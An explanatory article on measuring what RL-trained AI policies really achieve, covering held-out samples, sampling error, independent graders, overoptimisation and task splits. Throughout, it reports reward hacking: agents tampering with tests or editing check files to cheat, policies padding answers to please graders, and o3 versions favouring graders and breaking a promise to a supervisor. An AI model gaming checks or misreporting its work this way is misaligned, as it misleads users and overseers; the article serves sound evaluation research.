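# Measuring what a trained AI policy really achieves: independent evaluation samples, sampling error and outside audits of outcomes

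## What is being measured, and what has to be kept separate

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), this training has driven much of the recent progress in language-model reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

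When training ends, the developer has a score for how well the model did on its training tasks, by the scorer's standard. A customer usually wants to know how often the model will do the job properly on tasks it wasn't trained on. The training score tends to be higher than that rate, even when nobody has cheated, so the rate has to be measured separately.

### How a score shapes a model

A *policy* is a trained model viewed as a rule for producing an answer or a series of actions when given a task. A *grader* is any program, model or person that scores an attempt at a task. The *training grader* is the grader whose scores are used to train the policy.

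*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to a training service it is now winding down, summarizes the training loop in three steps, which are sample, grade and update. The platform takes a task from the training set, draws several responses from the model, and uses a grader to give each response a numerical reward. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that responses with higher rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. It repeats this for each task, sometimes going through the training set several times. The loop can only strengthen responses that the model produces during sampling, which is why OpenAI warns that a model that never succeeds at a task will not learn it this way.

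The reward is the update's only information about whether an answer is right. If the grader gives full marks to a wrong answer, the algorithm makes that answer more likely, as it would a right one. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the training grader's score in ways that do not achieve the intended result. While a job runs, OpenAI's service shows developers the average reward on the training tasks and on a validation set not used in training. The same grader produces both averages, so the guide warns that a model with a good final score may have overfitted its training data or learned to hack the grader.

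Reward is not always a count of successes. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a policy learning to write programs with machine-checked proofs earns some credit for partly completed proofs. The experiments therefore track both the reward and the share of held-out tasks that verify completely, because the reward might rise from more finished proofs or only from more partial credit.

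A hypothetical company trains an agent to repair software bugs. Each training task is a bug report and the code it concerns, and the training grader runs a set of tests on the repaired code. By the end of training, this grader rewards 94% of the agent's attempts. The company then collects 100 new bug reports, lets the finished agent try each one once, and has the results marked by an *independent grader*, meaning one that supplied no reward in training and had no part in choosing the policy. The independent grader passes 72 of the 100 attempts. A prospective buyer who sees both figures has to decide what conclusions they support.

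### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders compare strings. OpenAI's *Graders* lists exact matches, measures of text similarity, custom Python code and prompts to another model, which developers can combine. In the example in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, a model answers questions about a firm's security policy. Half its reward comes from an exact match on a short verdict and half from another model's score for the explanation.

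The usual grader for code is a *test suite*, a set of small programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes building these graders in bulk from pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that fixed a reported problem. The team separates each repair from the tests that came with it, restores the broken code, and accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

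That check shows that the tests can tell one broken version from one repaired version. They can still misjudge any other repair, by passing a bad one (a false positive) or failing a good one (a false negative). According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, one reason for false negatives is that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so a different but sound repair can fail on a detail that the tests require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 55% of the tasks it judged from SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks for training agents, had a test that rejects correct fixes. Some false positives come from gaps in the tests. Others come from hacks that the Qwen Team describe, in which an agent looks up the original fix online or tampers with the tests.

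When no program can check an answer, developers use learned graders. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns, typically from people's comparisons, to predict which of two responses they would prefer. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, its scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt, irrelevant features such as length can affect them, and training can push a policy past the point where a higher score still means better work (*overoptimisation*). A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model instructed to mark the attempt, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). With a rubric, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Judges can handle open-ended answers, but the same paper describes them as badly overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options, and a single token (a word or part of one) can fool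 them.

The Qwen Team rate human expert review as both faithful to what the user intended and hard to game, but they rule it out for training because it cannot scale to scoring every attempt. An evaluation of 100 attempts is small enough to use a grader that would be impractical for training, and an evaluator who reuses the training grader to save money loses that advantage.

### The true success rate

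Evaluators use trials to estimate a policy's unknown probability of success. For robots, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) defines this true success rate as the policy's expected success when starting conditions are drawn at random from a stated distribution.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the same idea for language-model agents in two stages. Take one task, x. The agent's behaviour varies from attempt to attempt, so it has some probability ρ(x) of succeeding at x, where a grader decides what counts as success. Now let tasks arrive at random from a population in which task x has probability P(x). The success rate over the population is the average of the task-level probabilities, each weighted by how often its task turns up:

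p = Σ P(x) · ρ(x)

Their example has a population of two tasks. The agent succeeds at the harder one with probability 0.2 and at the easier one with probability 0.8, and the harder one makes up three quarters of the work. The success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the easier task makes up three quarters instead, the same agent's success rate rises to 0.65 because the population has changed.

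Rankings on real benchmarks can also depend on how tasks are weighted. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug-fixing, draws its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 code repositories, and the usual score counts every task equally. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recomputed the scores of 134 submissions with every repository counting equally. The largest change was 12.0 percentage points. One of the two submissions tied at 79.2% dropped to 76.8%, while one that had scored 78.8% ranked first with 78.0%. The uncertainty on these figures is far too wide to say which agent is better. Neither weighting is the correct one, and neither suits a buyer whose code resembles that of a single repository.

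The standard of success matters just as much, since ρ(x) depends on what the grader accepts. Huang also examined 1,302 recorded attempts by web-browsing agents, each graded both by human experts and automatically. The success rate was 7.9 points higher than the experts' figure when the judge was built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, and 8.6 points lower with an automatic functional check. The best agent also differed between the experts' labels and the judge's. For code, whether a project's maintainers would accept a fix is a stricter and more practical standard than whether it passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing fixes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not read this as a hard limit on ability,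 because the agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human developer would.

A full statement of the rate also specifies the model's set-up, including its tools, its budget and the number of attempts it gets. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, Huang reports that o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% on the telecom tasks, depending on the mode the evaluators ran it in. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, instead of judging a single attempt, raised the scores of comparable systems by 17.7 to 20.4 points. The invented company should therefore state that its 72 comes from one attempt at each bug report, and specify the kind of bug report and whose grading standard it used.

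### Bias and sampling error

An estimate can miss the true success rate in two ways, and they add up:

estimate = true success rate + bias + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance in which tasks the evaluator drew and how the policy behaved on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, so a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The held-out sets in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* contain between 58 and 129 tasks, so a one-point difference between evaluations amounts to one or two tasks changing between pass and fail. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many tasks.

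Bias is the error that would remain after infinitely many trials. If the invented company ran its agent a million more times on the training tasks and scored every attempt with the training grader, it would get a figure near 94% with almost no sampling error, but it would learn nothing more about how the agent performs on fresh bugs. A large sample can even mislead here, because it puts a very narrow error bar around the wrong number.

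Repeating attempts at the same 100 tasks gives a more precise success rate on those tasks, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on others. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The US standards agency NIST draws a similar distinction in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, which is what a buyer nearly always cares about. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is too little evidence that they differ on the wider universe.

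### Three separations

More trials will not remove bias, so the evaluation has to be designed to prevent it. The tasks, the grader, and the people who check the outcome have to be separate from both training and the developer.

Testing a policy on an *independent sample* removes the error that arises when it has fitted the particular tasks it practised on. Such a sample consists of tasks from the intended population that were not used to train or choose the policy, and the final policy attempts them afresh. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, the final policy averaged a reward of 0.752 on training tasks and 0.539 on validation tasks. The same automatic verifier scored both sets, so a change of grader cannot explain the drop. NIST goes further in a testing programme it launched in July 2026, which uses datasets that model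 developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

When a policy has learned to exploit the training grader's mistakes, using a separate grader removes the resulting error, but using fresh tasks with the same grader does not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the scores of one language-model judge. They had that judge and a panel of three stronger judges from different model families mark the same responses to test-set prompts against the same rubrics. When the training judge was weak, its scores on these prompts climbed steeply while the panel's levelled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same comparison to monitor training, grading every test response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family.

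In an *outcome audit*, independent people check a sample of finished results against the standard that users care about. This removes the error that arises when the developer's definition or scoring of success departs from that standard. An independent grader can miss this error if it uses the developer's definition. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but judges asked for an overall verdict without the rubric preferred those of the original, untrained model. The rubric had left things out, so every grader that followed it missed them too.

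For the invented coding agent, a small table shows what the company has measured so far.

| | Training grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 94% | not measured |
| Fresh tasks | not measured | 72 of 100 |

Both the tasks and the grader changed between the two known figures, so we can't tell how much of the 22-point gap comes from each change or from chance. Running the training grader on the 100 fresh attempts would take little work and would help separate these causes. If it passes about 94 of them, the two graders use different standards for a good repair. If it passes about 72, the tasks are the likelier cause, either because the agent overfitted its training set or because the fresh bugs are harder.

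The buyer can ignore the 94% and start from the 72 repairs out of 100. Another 100 tasks could easily have given 67 or 77. The independent grader also makes mistakes, and the buyer's bugs may not resemble the ones the company collected. No one has yet asked the people who maintain the code whether they would accept the 72 repairs.

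## Why the training grader must not grade the result

Suppose a grader scores 100 of a model's answers to the same question, and we keep the answer with the highest score. That answer is probably good, but the grader probably also overrated it, because overrated answers are more likely to come first. Its score is therefore probably too high to be an accurate measure of its quality.

Over thousands of tasks, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether they are good or merely overrated. The training grader will therefore tend to overrate the finished policy, even if the grader's errors cancelled out before training.

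### What selection does to a score

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let the score of an answer be

S = Q + E

where Q is the answer's true quality and E is the grader's error. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither gives any information about the other. This grader is unbiased, in that its scores are right on average over everything the model produces.

The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score is 2.508 × 1.414 ≈ 3.55. Quality and error count equally in the score and have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error, because choosing the highest score favors candidates with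 high error.

The even split comes from the equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) prove the general rule that quality's share of a high score is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). If the errors had a quarter of the variance of quality, four fifths of the winning score would come from quality.

Suppose a second grader marks the winning answer. Its score is T = Q + F, where the error F also has mean 0 and variance 1, so this grader is no more accurate than the first. But F played no part in choosing the winner, so if F is unrelated to E, it still averages 0 among the winners. Over many questions, the second grader's scores therefore average 1.77, which is the winners' true average Q. Its score for a single answer can easily be off by a point. A noisier grader would be off by more, but its average would still approach 1.77 with enough questions.

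The second grader's score is also biased if its error, F, is correlated with the training grader's error, E. When E and F have the same variance, the bias is their correlation times 1.77. At a correlation of 0.5, an answer with 1.77 points of E has on average about 0.89 points of F, so the second grader gives it an average score of 2.66. At a correlation of 1, it gives 3.55, the same as the training grader.

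This arithmetic also shows when two simple remedies will work. Running the training grader again helps only with errors that change from run to run, such as those of a language-model judge that gives different verdicts on the same answer. It doesn't help with a test suite, which makes the same mistake about the same code every time. Averaging a panel of judges cancels errors peculiar to each judge, but if every judge's errors correlate 0.5 with those of the training grader, the panel's average is still 2.66, no matter how many judges it has.

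The same argument applies to pass/fail grades. Suppose that early in training, 20% of the repairs by the invented company's coding agent are right. The test suite passes all of those and one in eight of the wrong ones, so 30% of repairs pass. If training eliminates the repairs that fail, the pass rate rises to 100% and the share of right repairs rises to 20/30, or 67%. A second test suite with the same error rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first suite's, will pass the 67% and an eighth of the remaining 33%, or 71% in total. It overstates the agent's success by 4 points, while the training suite overstates it by 33. The 4 points remain because these invented suites sometimes pass wrong repairs but never fail right ones. An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them.

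### How graders come to share errors

Two test suites will miss the same errors if their writers misread the same bug report in the same way. Language-model judges also seem to share many errors, even when they come from different companies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning, cites a finding that nine frontier judges count as about two independent votes. By the usual formula, nine equally correlated votes equal two independent ones when the pairwise correlation is about 0.44, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

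An experiment with planted errors suggests how such overlap can mislead an evaluator. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a language-model judge's scores plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. They recorded the judge's score without the bonus as a reference. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the rewarded score then kept climbing while the reference score stalled or fell.

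Wang and colleagues then tested the finished models on benchmarks. On a strict test of instruction following, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7, down from 31.7 before training, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without the bonus scored only 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to the same habits that the policy had learned to exploit. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, but anyone who ran only that benchmark would have chosen the worse model.

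### Overoptimisation curves

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues measured how quickly this happens to a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict the gold model's choices. They optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

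They optimised with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, the procedure in the example above, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

To express how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Draw a response from the optimised policy and ask how many times more probable it is under that policy than it was under the initial one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

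KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)], over responses y drawn from π

Here π is the optimised policy and π₀ the initial one. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score R, measured from its starting level:

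Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation raises true reward at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks as optimisation continues. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only the proxy can't tell that the policy is getting worse.

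The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Their reinforcement-learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinite slope there.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization against the proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep a policy close to its starting point, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

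In one example from the paper, the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy picks a sponge as the best of 10 answers and a description of a tornado as the best of 100. From the first pick to the second, the proxy score rises from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score falls from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for individual questions are erratic, though, and the pick from 30,000 answers is a pothole, which has a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

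The gold model is also a reward model, with the same architecture as the proxies. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how the gold model's scores differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may limit how well the results transfer. If the gold model shares some of the proxies' errors in predicting human preferences, the loss as people would judge it could be larger than the curves show.

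### Why noise alone cannot make quality fall

In the model at the start of this section, true quality is always half the score, so harder selection always produces better answers. It also widens the gap between their scores and their true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error cannot explain their curves, where the true score rises and then falls. Either something else causes the fall, or the noise does not follow a bell curve.

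Their explanation is that optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout that data. The proxy learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the proxy still rewards it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to failures of this sort.

The model reproduces the fall after a small change, in which one answer in 100 has a true quality of −1 but contains a trick that earns it a score of 10. The figures below are averages over many questions, calculated from the model.

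| Answers drawn | Score, noise only | Quality, noise only | Score, with the trick | Quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.92 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.64 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

With ten draws, the trick seldom appears and selection mostly helps. With 100 draws, it appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it does. The trick is so rare that it hardly affects the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, so a check of the grader before optimisation could easily miss it.

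In experiments, random grading errors harmed training much less than an error the policy could learn to exploit. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues randomly reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% under clean training. The policy could learn to write "python" to get the reward, but it couldn't exploit the random reversals because they were unrelated to what it wrote.

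Graders can also get worse as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Developers can respond by periodically retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a small amount remained after four rounds in every variant. Retraining improves the training grader, but the developer still needs a separate grader to measure how good the policy is.

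### A test with an exact answer key

In most settings, any claim that a grader misled a policy rests on another fallible grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the right answer exactly. The task concerns access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can check them all and find every minimal set of features that is enough to settle a given decision.

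A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The exact grader, or oracle, gave high marks to explanations that cited only the features that mattered and left none of them out. The researchers then damaged this grader in seven ways and trained a copy of the model on each damaged version for 150 steps. The exact grader also scored every attempt. All copies started from a true score of 0.731. The table gives their true scores on 96 held-out cases after training, each with a standard error of roughly 0.02. Two figures for one setting come from separate runs.

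| Training grader | What was wrong with it | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | asked only whether the cited features were enough | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall-only | ignored irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | checked the decision and ignored the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | misread each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
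| Noisy, 30% | misread each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Out of date | lacked one of the rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Coarse | could not tell related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | used a model to read the citations | 0.865 |

The sufficiency grader cannot penalise a model for citing unnecessary features, and a model that cites nearly every feature will almost certainly include enough of them. In the first run, the grader's score on the held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Over the two runs, the number of features cited rose from between five and six to about eight. Training on the exact grader raised the true score to an average of 0.871, so the model was capable of doing better.

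Arunkumar and colleagues call a grader *optimistic* if its scores are above the truth on average. Both graders that ignored padding were optimistic, and the policy exploited both. The outcome-only grader failed because nearly every attempt got the decision right and therefore full marks, which left the policy with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

The last three graders in the table did little or no harm. Their scores were inaccurate but mostly put explanations in the right order, and this kind of training relies mostly on the order. The researchers expected hacking with the language-model judge because it had overrated explanations at the start of training, but the policy trained on it ended level with the controls.

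Further runs reproduced the damage, but it was smaller. The researchers trained ten more models with the sufficiency grader, varying the base model, the software and the numerical precision. All ten scored below their exact-grader controls, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. The grader overstated results more consistently than it harmed the policy. The overstatement ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 across the runs, so the grader's report of the result was badly wrong even where training on it did the policy little harm.

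### Success and failure can rise together

A falling true score is at least a clear warning if someone is measuring it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case without that warning in *CRITICHACK*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the attempt. The simulator separately recorded which drawer moved.

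Training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. It also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers used the simulator's record of success as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings rose by 1.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

Robometer had looked like a decent grader beforehand. It scored a random success by the untrained robot above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer opening only 54% of the time. In a related set of attempts, the success test from Robometer's published training recipe accepted 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-drawer openings. Using that test to compute a success rate would therefore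 count most of the new failures as successes.

### Policies that learn to please graders

The drift described so far is towards one particular grader's mistakes, and a grader with different mistakes can expose it. A capable model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

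A model that optimises for the grader's approval and one that optimises for helping the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work, so the tendency to favour the grader is hard to see in ordinary behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is favouring the grader over the user.

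Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was strong on some evaluations and mixed on others. How the models resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases but often failed for the model trained to please users.

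The same method gave more striking results in a test of honesty, where the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When those preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

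Højmark and colleagues give a reason to be careful about which graders count as independent, although they did not measure inflated success rates, so their results are hard to read as an estimate of bias. Their definition of a grader covers those that score a model in testing as well as those that supply reward. A policy that has learned to look for whatever is scoring it may do so in the evaluation too. If it then tailors its answers to the new grader, that grader could make the same errors as the training grader, which using separate graders was supposed to prevent. One defence is to judge finished work by its consequences, such as whether repaired software keeps running, because an answer that merely looks right is less likely to produce them.

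### Why a cheap grader may train a policy but not certify it

Developers don't seem to need the best graders for training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 different language models as training judges. Three frontier models that had supplied none of the rewards (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the results.

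Cheap judges often did very well. Gemma 4 26B cost about 99% less to run than the frontier models under the study's grading procedure, and the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with it as judge scored on average 0.01 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Judges that agreed more closely with the frontier models were not reliably better for training. On the full set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

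When one of the judges, Qwen3 8B, trained on its own judgments, its score fell from 0.16 to 0.08 on the hard medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.11 on the full set. Its agreement with the frontier models had not predicted this drop. On the hard questions, it and Gemma 4 26B agreed with them equally closely, yet Gemma's policy scored 0.34.

Training with the same judge also left the two smaller Qwen3 models below their starting scores, even though they were not grading themselves, so self-grading cannot explain all of the failures. Plesner and colleagues report that training went poorly or collapsed in these runs but do not settle on a cause. The case shows that a judge can do reasonably well on a fixed set of answers and still produce a bad policy, and that it took other graders to detect the problem.

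A grader can be good enough for training but unfit for reporting results, because training and reporting use its scores differently. The training method in this study, like the one Arunkumar and colleagues used, compares each response's score with the average for all responses to the same prompt. If a grader marks every response 0.3 too low, the differences from the average stay the same, so the policy learns just as well. But a success rate calculated from those scores would be 0.3 too low.

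The out-of-date grader in the access-rule experiment comes close to this case. The policies it trained reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as the controls, but the grader gave them only 0.619 and 0.458 at the end of training. A developer who relied on the grader's scores might have discarded two good models.

The result for cheap judges therefore depends on the more expensive ones. The scores of the 12 training judges alone would not have provided a sound way to tell which policies were good, because each judge used its own scale and scored a policy that had optimised against it. The frontier models' verdicts aren't definitive either. Two human reviewers found no errors in a spot check of 50 of Claude's verdicts, but Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may share biases, and they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

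For the invented company, choosing a grader for the next training run and choosing one for the 100 fresh bug reports are separate decisions. A test suite that ranks repairs roughly correctly may be fine for training, provided the agent can't easily learn to trigger its mistakes. The grader for the fresh bugs has to measure the pass rate accurately, on repairs from an agent that has been adapting to the first suite throughout its training. The company should choose this second grader mainly for how little its mistakes overlap with the first suite's, and accept some extra noise if necessary.

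## Drawing tasks that training has not touched

Even if the invented company's grader judged every repair correctly, the training curve would be a poor guide to how often the finished agent fixes a new bug. Most of the grades would be for earlier versions of the agent, working on bugs it had practised on, and the training software might have picked those bugs for their difficulty.

### What the training curve averages over

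A training curve plots the average reward for each batch of attempts, and each batch comes from a slightly out-of-date policy. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 512 mathematics problems, and the algorithm then updates it 16 times before collecting more. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues collect attempts continuously and let training run up to eight updates ahead of the policy that produces them. A lag of a few updates rarely matters, but smoothing the curve adds to it. If the success rate is rising by one percentage point every ten steps, the average of the last 100 steps is about five points too low.

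Repeating tasks during training tends to make the training reward curve too high. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a run that went through its training tasks about 13 times, with eight attempts at each task per pass. Late in training, the policy was still improving on those tasks, but its validation results had begun to diverge from its training results. In *DeltaMem* (2026), by contrast, which trains models to manage a memory of past conversations, the validation reward followed the training reward closely until both settled at about 0.75. A developer needs a held-out set to tell which case applies.

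Many training systems also filter their tasks. If all attempts at a problem get the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the DAPO system drops problems that the policy always or never solves. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes both kinds after each pass through the data, then readmits each unsolved problem with 10% probability and each solved one with 1%. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps only problems on which at least half of the attempts fail, so the average success rate on those problems can never exceed 50%, however good the policy becomes.

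Filtering tasks can raise or lower the average success rate seen in training. If an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20, its success rate is 70%. If the software drops the tasks that the agent always or never solves, the training average is 50%. If it drops only the unsolvable ones, the average is 87.5%.

Training rewards are therefore hard to compare between runs that use different tasks. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared several ways of choosing training problems. The method with the lowest training reward, 0.265, led to the highest score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18. The paper attributes this to the model learning more from problems it mostly fails. Part of the effect may arise simply because runs on harder problems earn less reward,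 regardless of how much the model learns. *DAPO* also reports that final training reward often had little relation to validation accuracy, and attributes this to overfitting.

Finally, the policy may run under different settings in training and in use. Khatri and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at 12,288 tokens in most of their runs, and a customer might allow more. The *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, may also differ. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles where they could cheat by editing the files that defined and checked the puzzle. One model cheated 96% of the time at temperature 0 and 85% at temperature 1, while another cheated 61% and 60% of the time. No standard correction converts results from one setting to another,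 so the evaluator has to measure at the setting the customer will use.

### From a population to a frozen sample

The evaluator first writes down the population, before looking at any tasks. For the invented company, it might be all the bug reports customers will file over the next six months that a developer would consider worth fixing. Without a written definition, the sample drifts towards bugs that are easy to collect and grade, which may also be easier to fix. The evaluator can detect this drift by comparing the sample with customers' recent bugs on simple features, such as programming language and the size of the fix.

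The evaluator next lists the sources that tasks could come from, with the number of eligible tasks in each. Statisticians call this list a *sampling frame*. Tasks from unlisted sources cannot enter the sample, and neither can tasks that the evaluator rejects. If 200 of 300 candidate bugs drop out because the old software will not build, the success rate applies only to bugs in projects that still build. A log of rejections and the reasons for them lets readers see which kinds of task were excluded.

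The evaluator then divides the material between training and evaluation by source, so that all bugs from a given code repository fall on the same side. Dividing it bug by bug would leak information from training into evaluation, because two reports may describe the same fault, and even unrelated bugs in one repository share conventions and helper functions that the agent learns in training. To detect this leak, the evaluator can compare held-out bugs from repositories used in training with bugs of similar difficulty from new ones. A clearly higher success rate on the familiar repositories suggests that the agent is using what it learned there. Bugs from one repository also tend to pass or fail together, which affects the standard error.

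Related tasks can be hard to spot. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts for training a cheating detector. Some programming problems appeared in two versions, one with tests the agent could edit and one with tests it could not. When the researchers moved 125 problems into the test set, they also removed 18,083 attempts at the other version of those problems from the training set.

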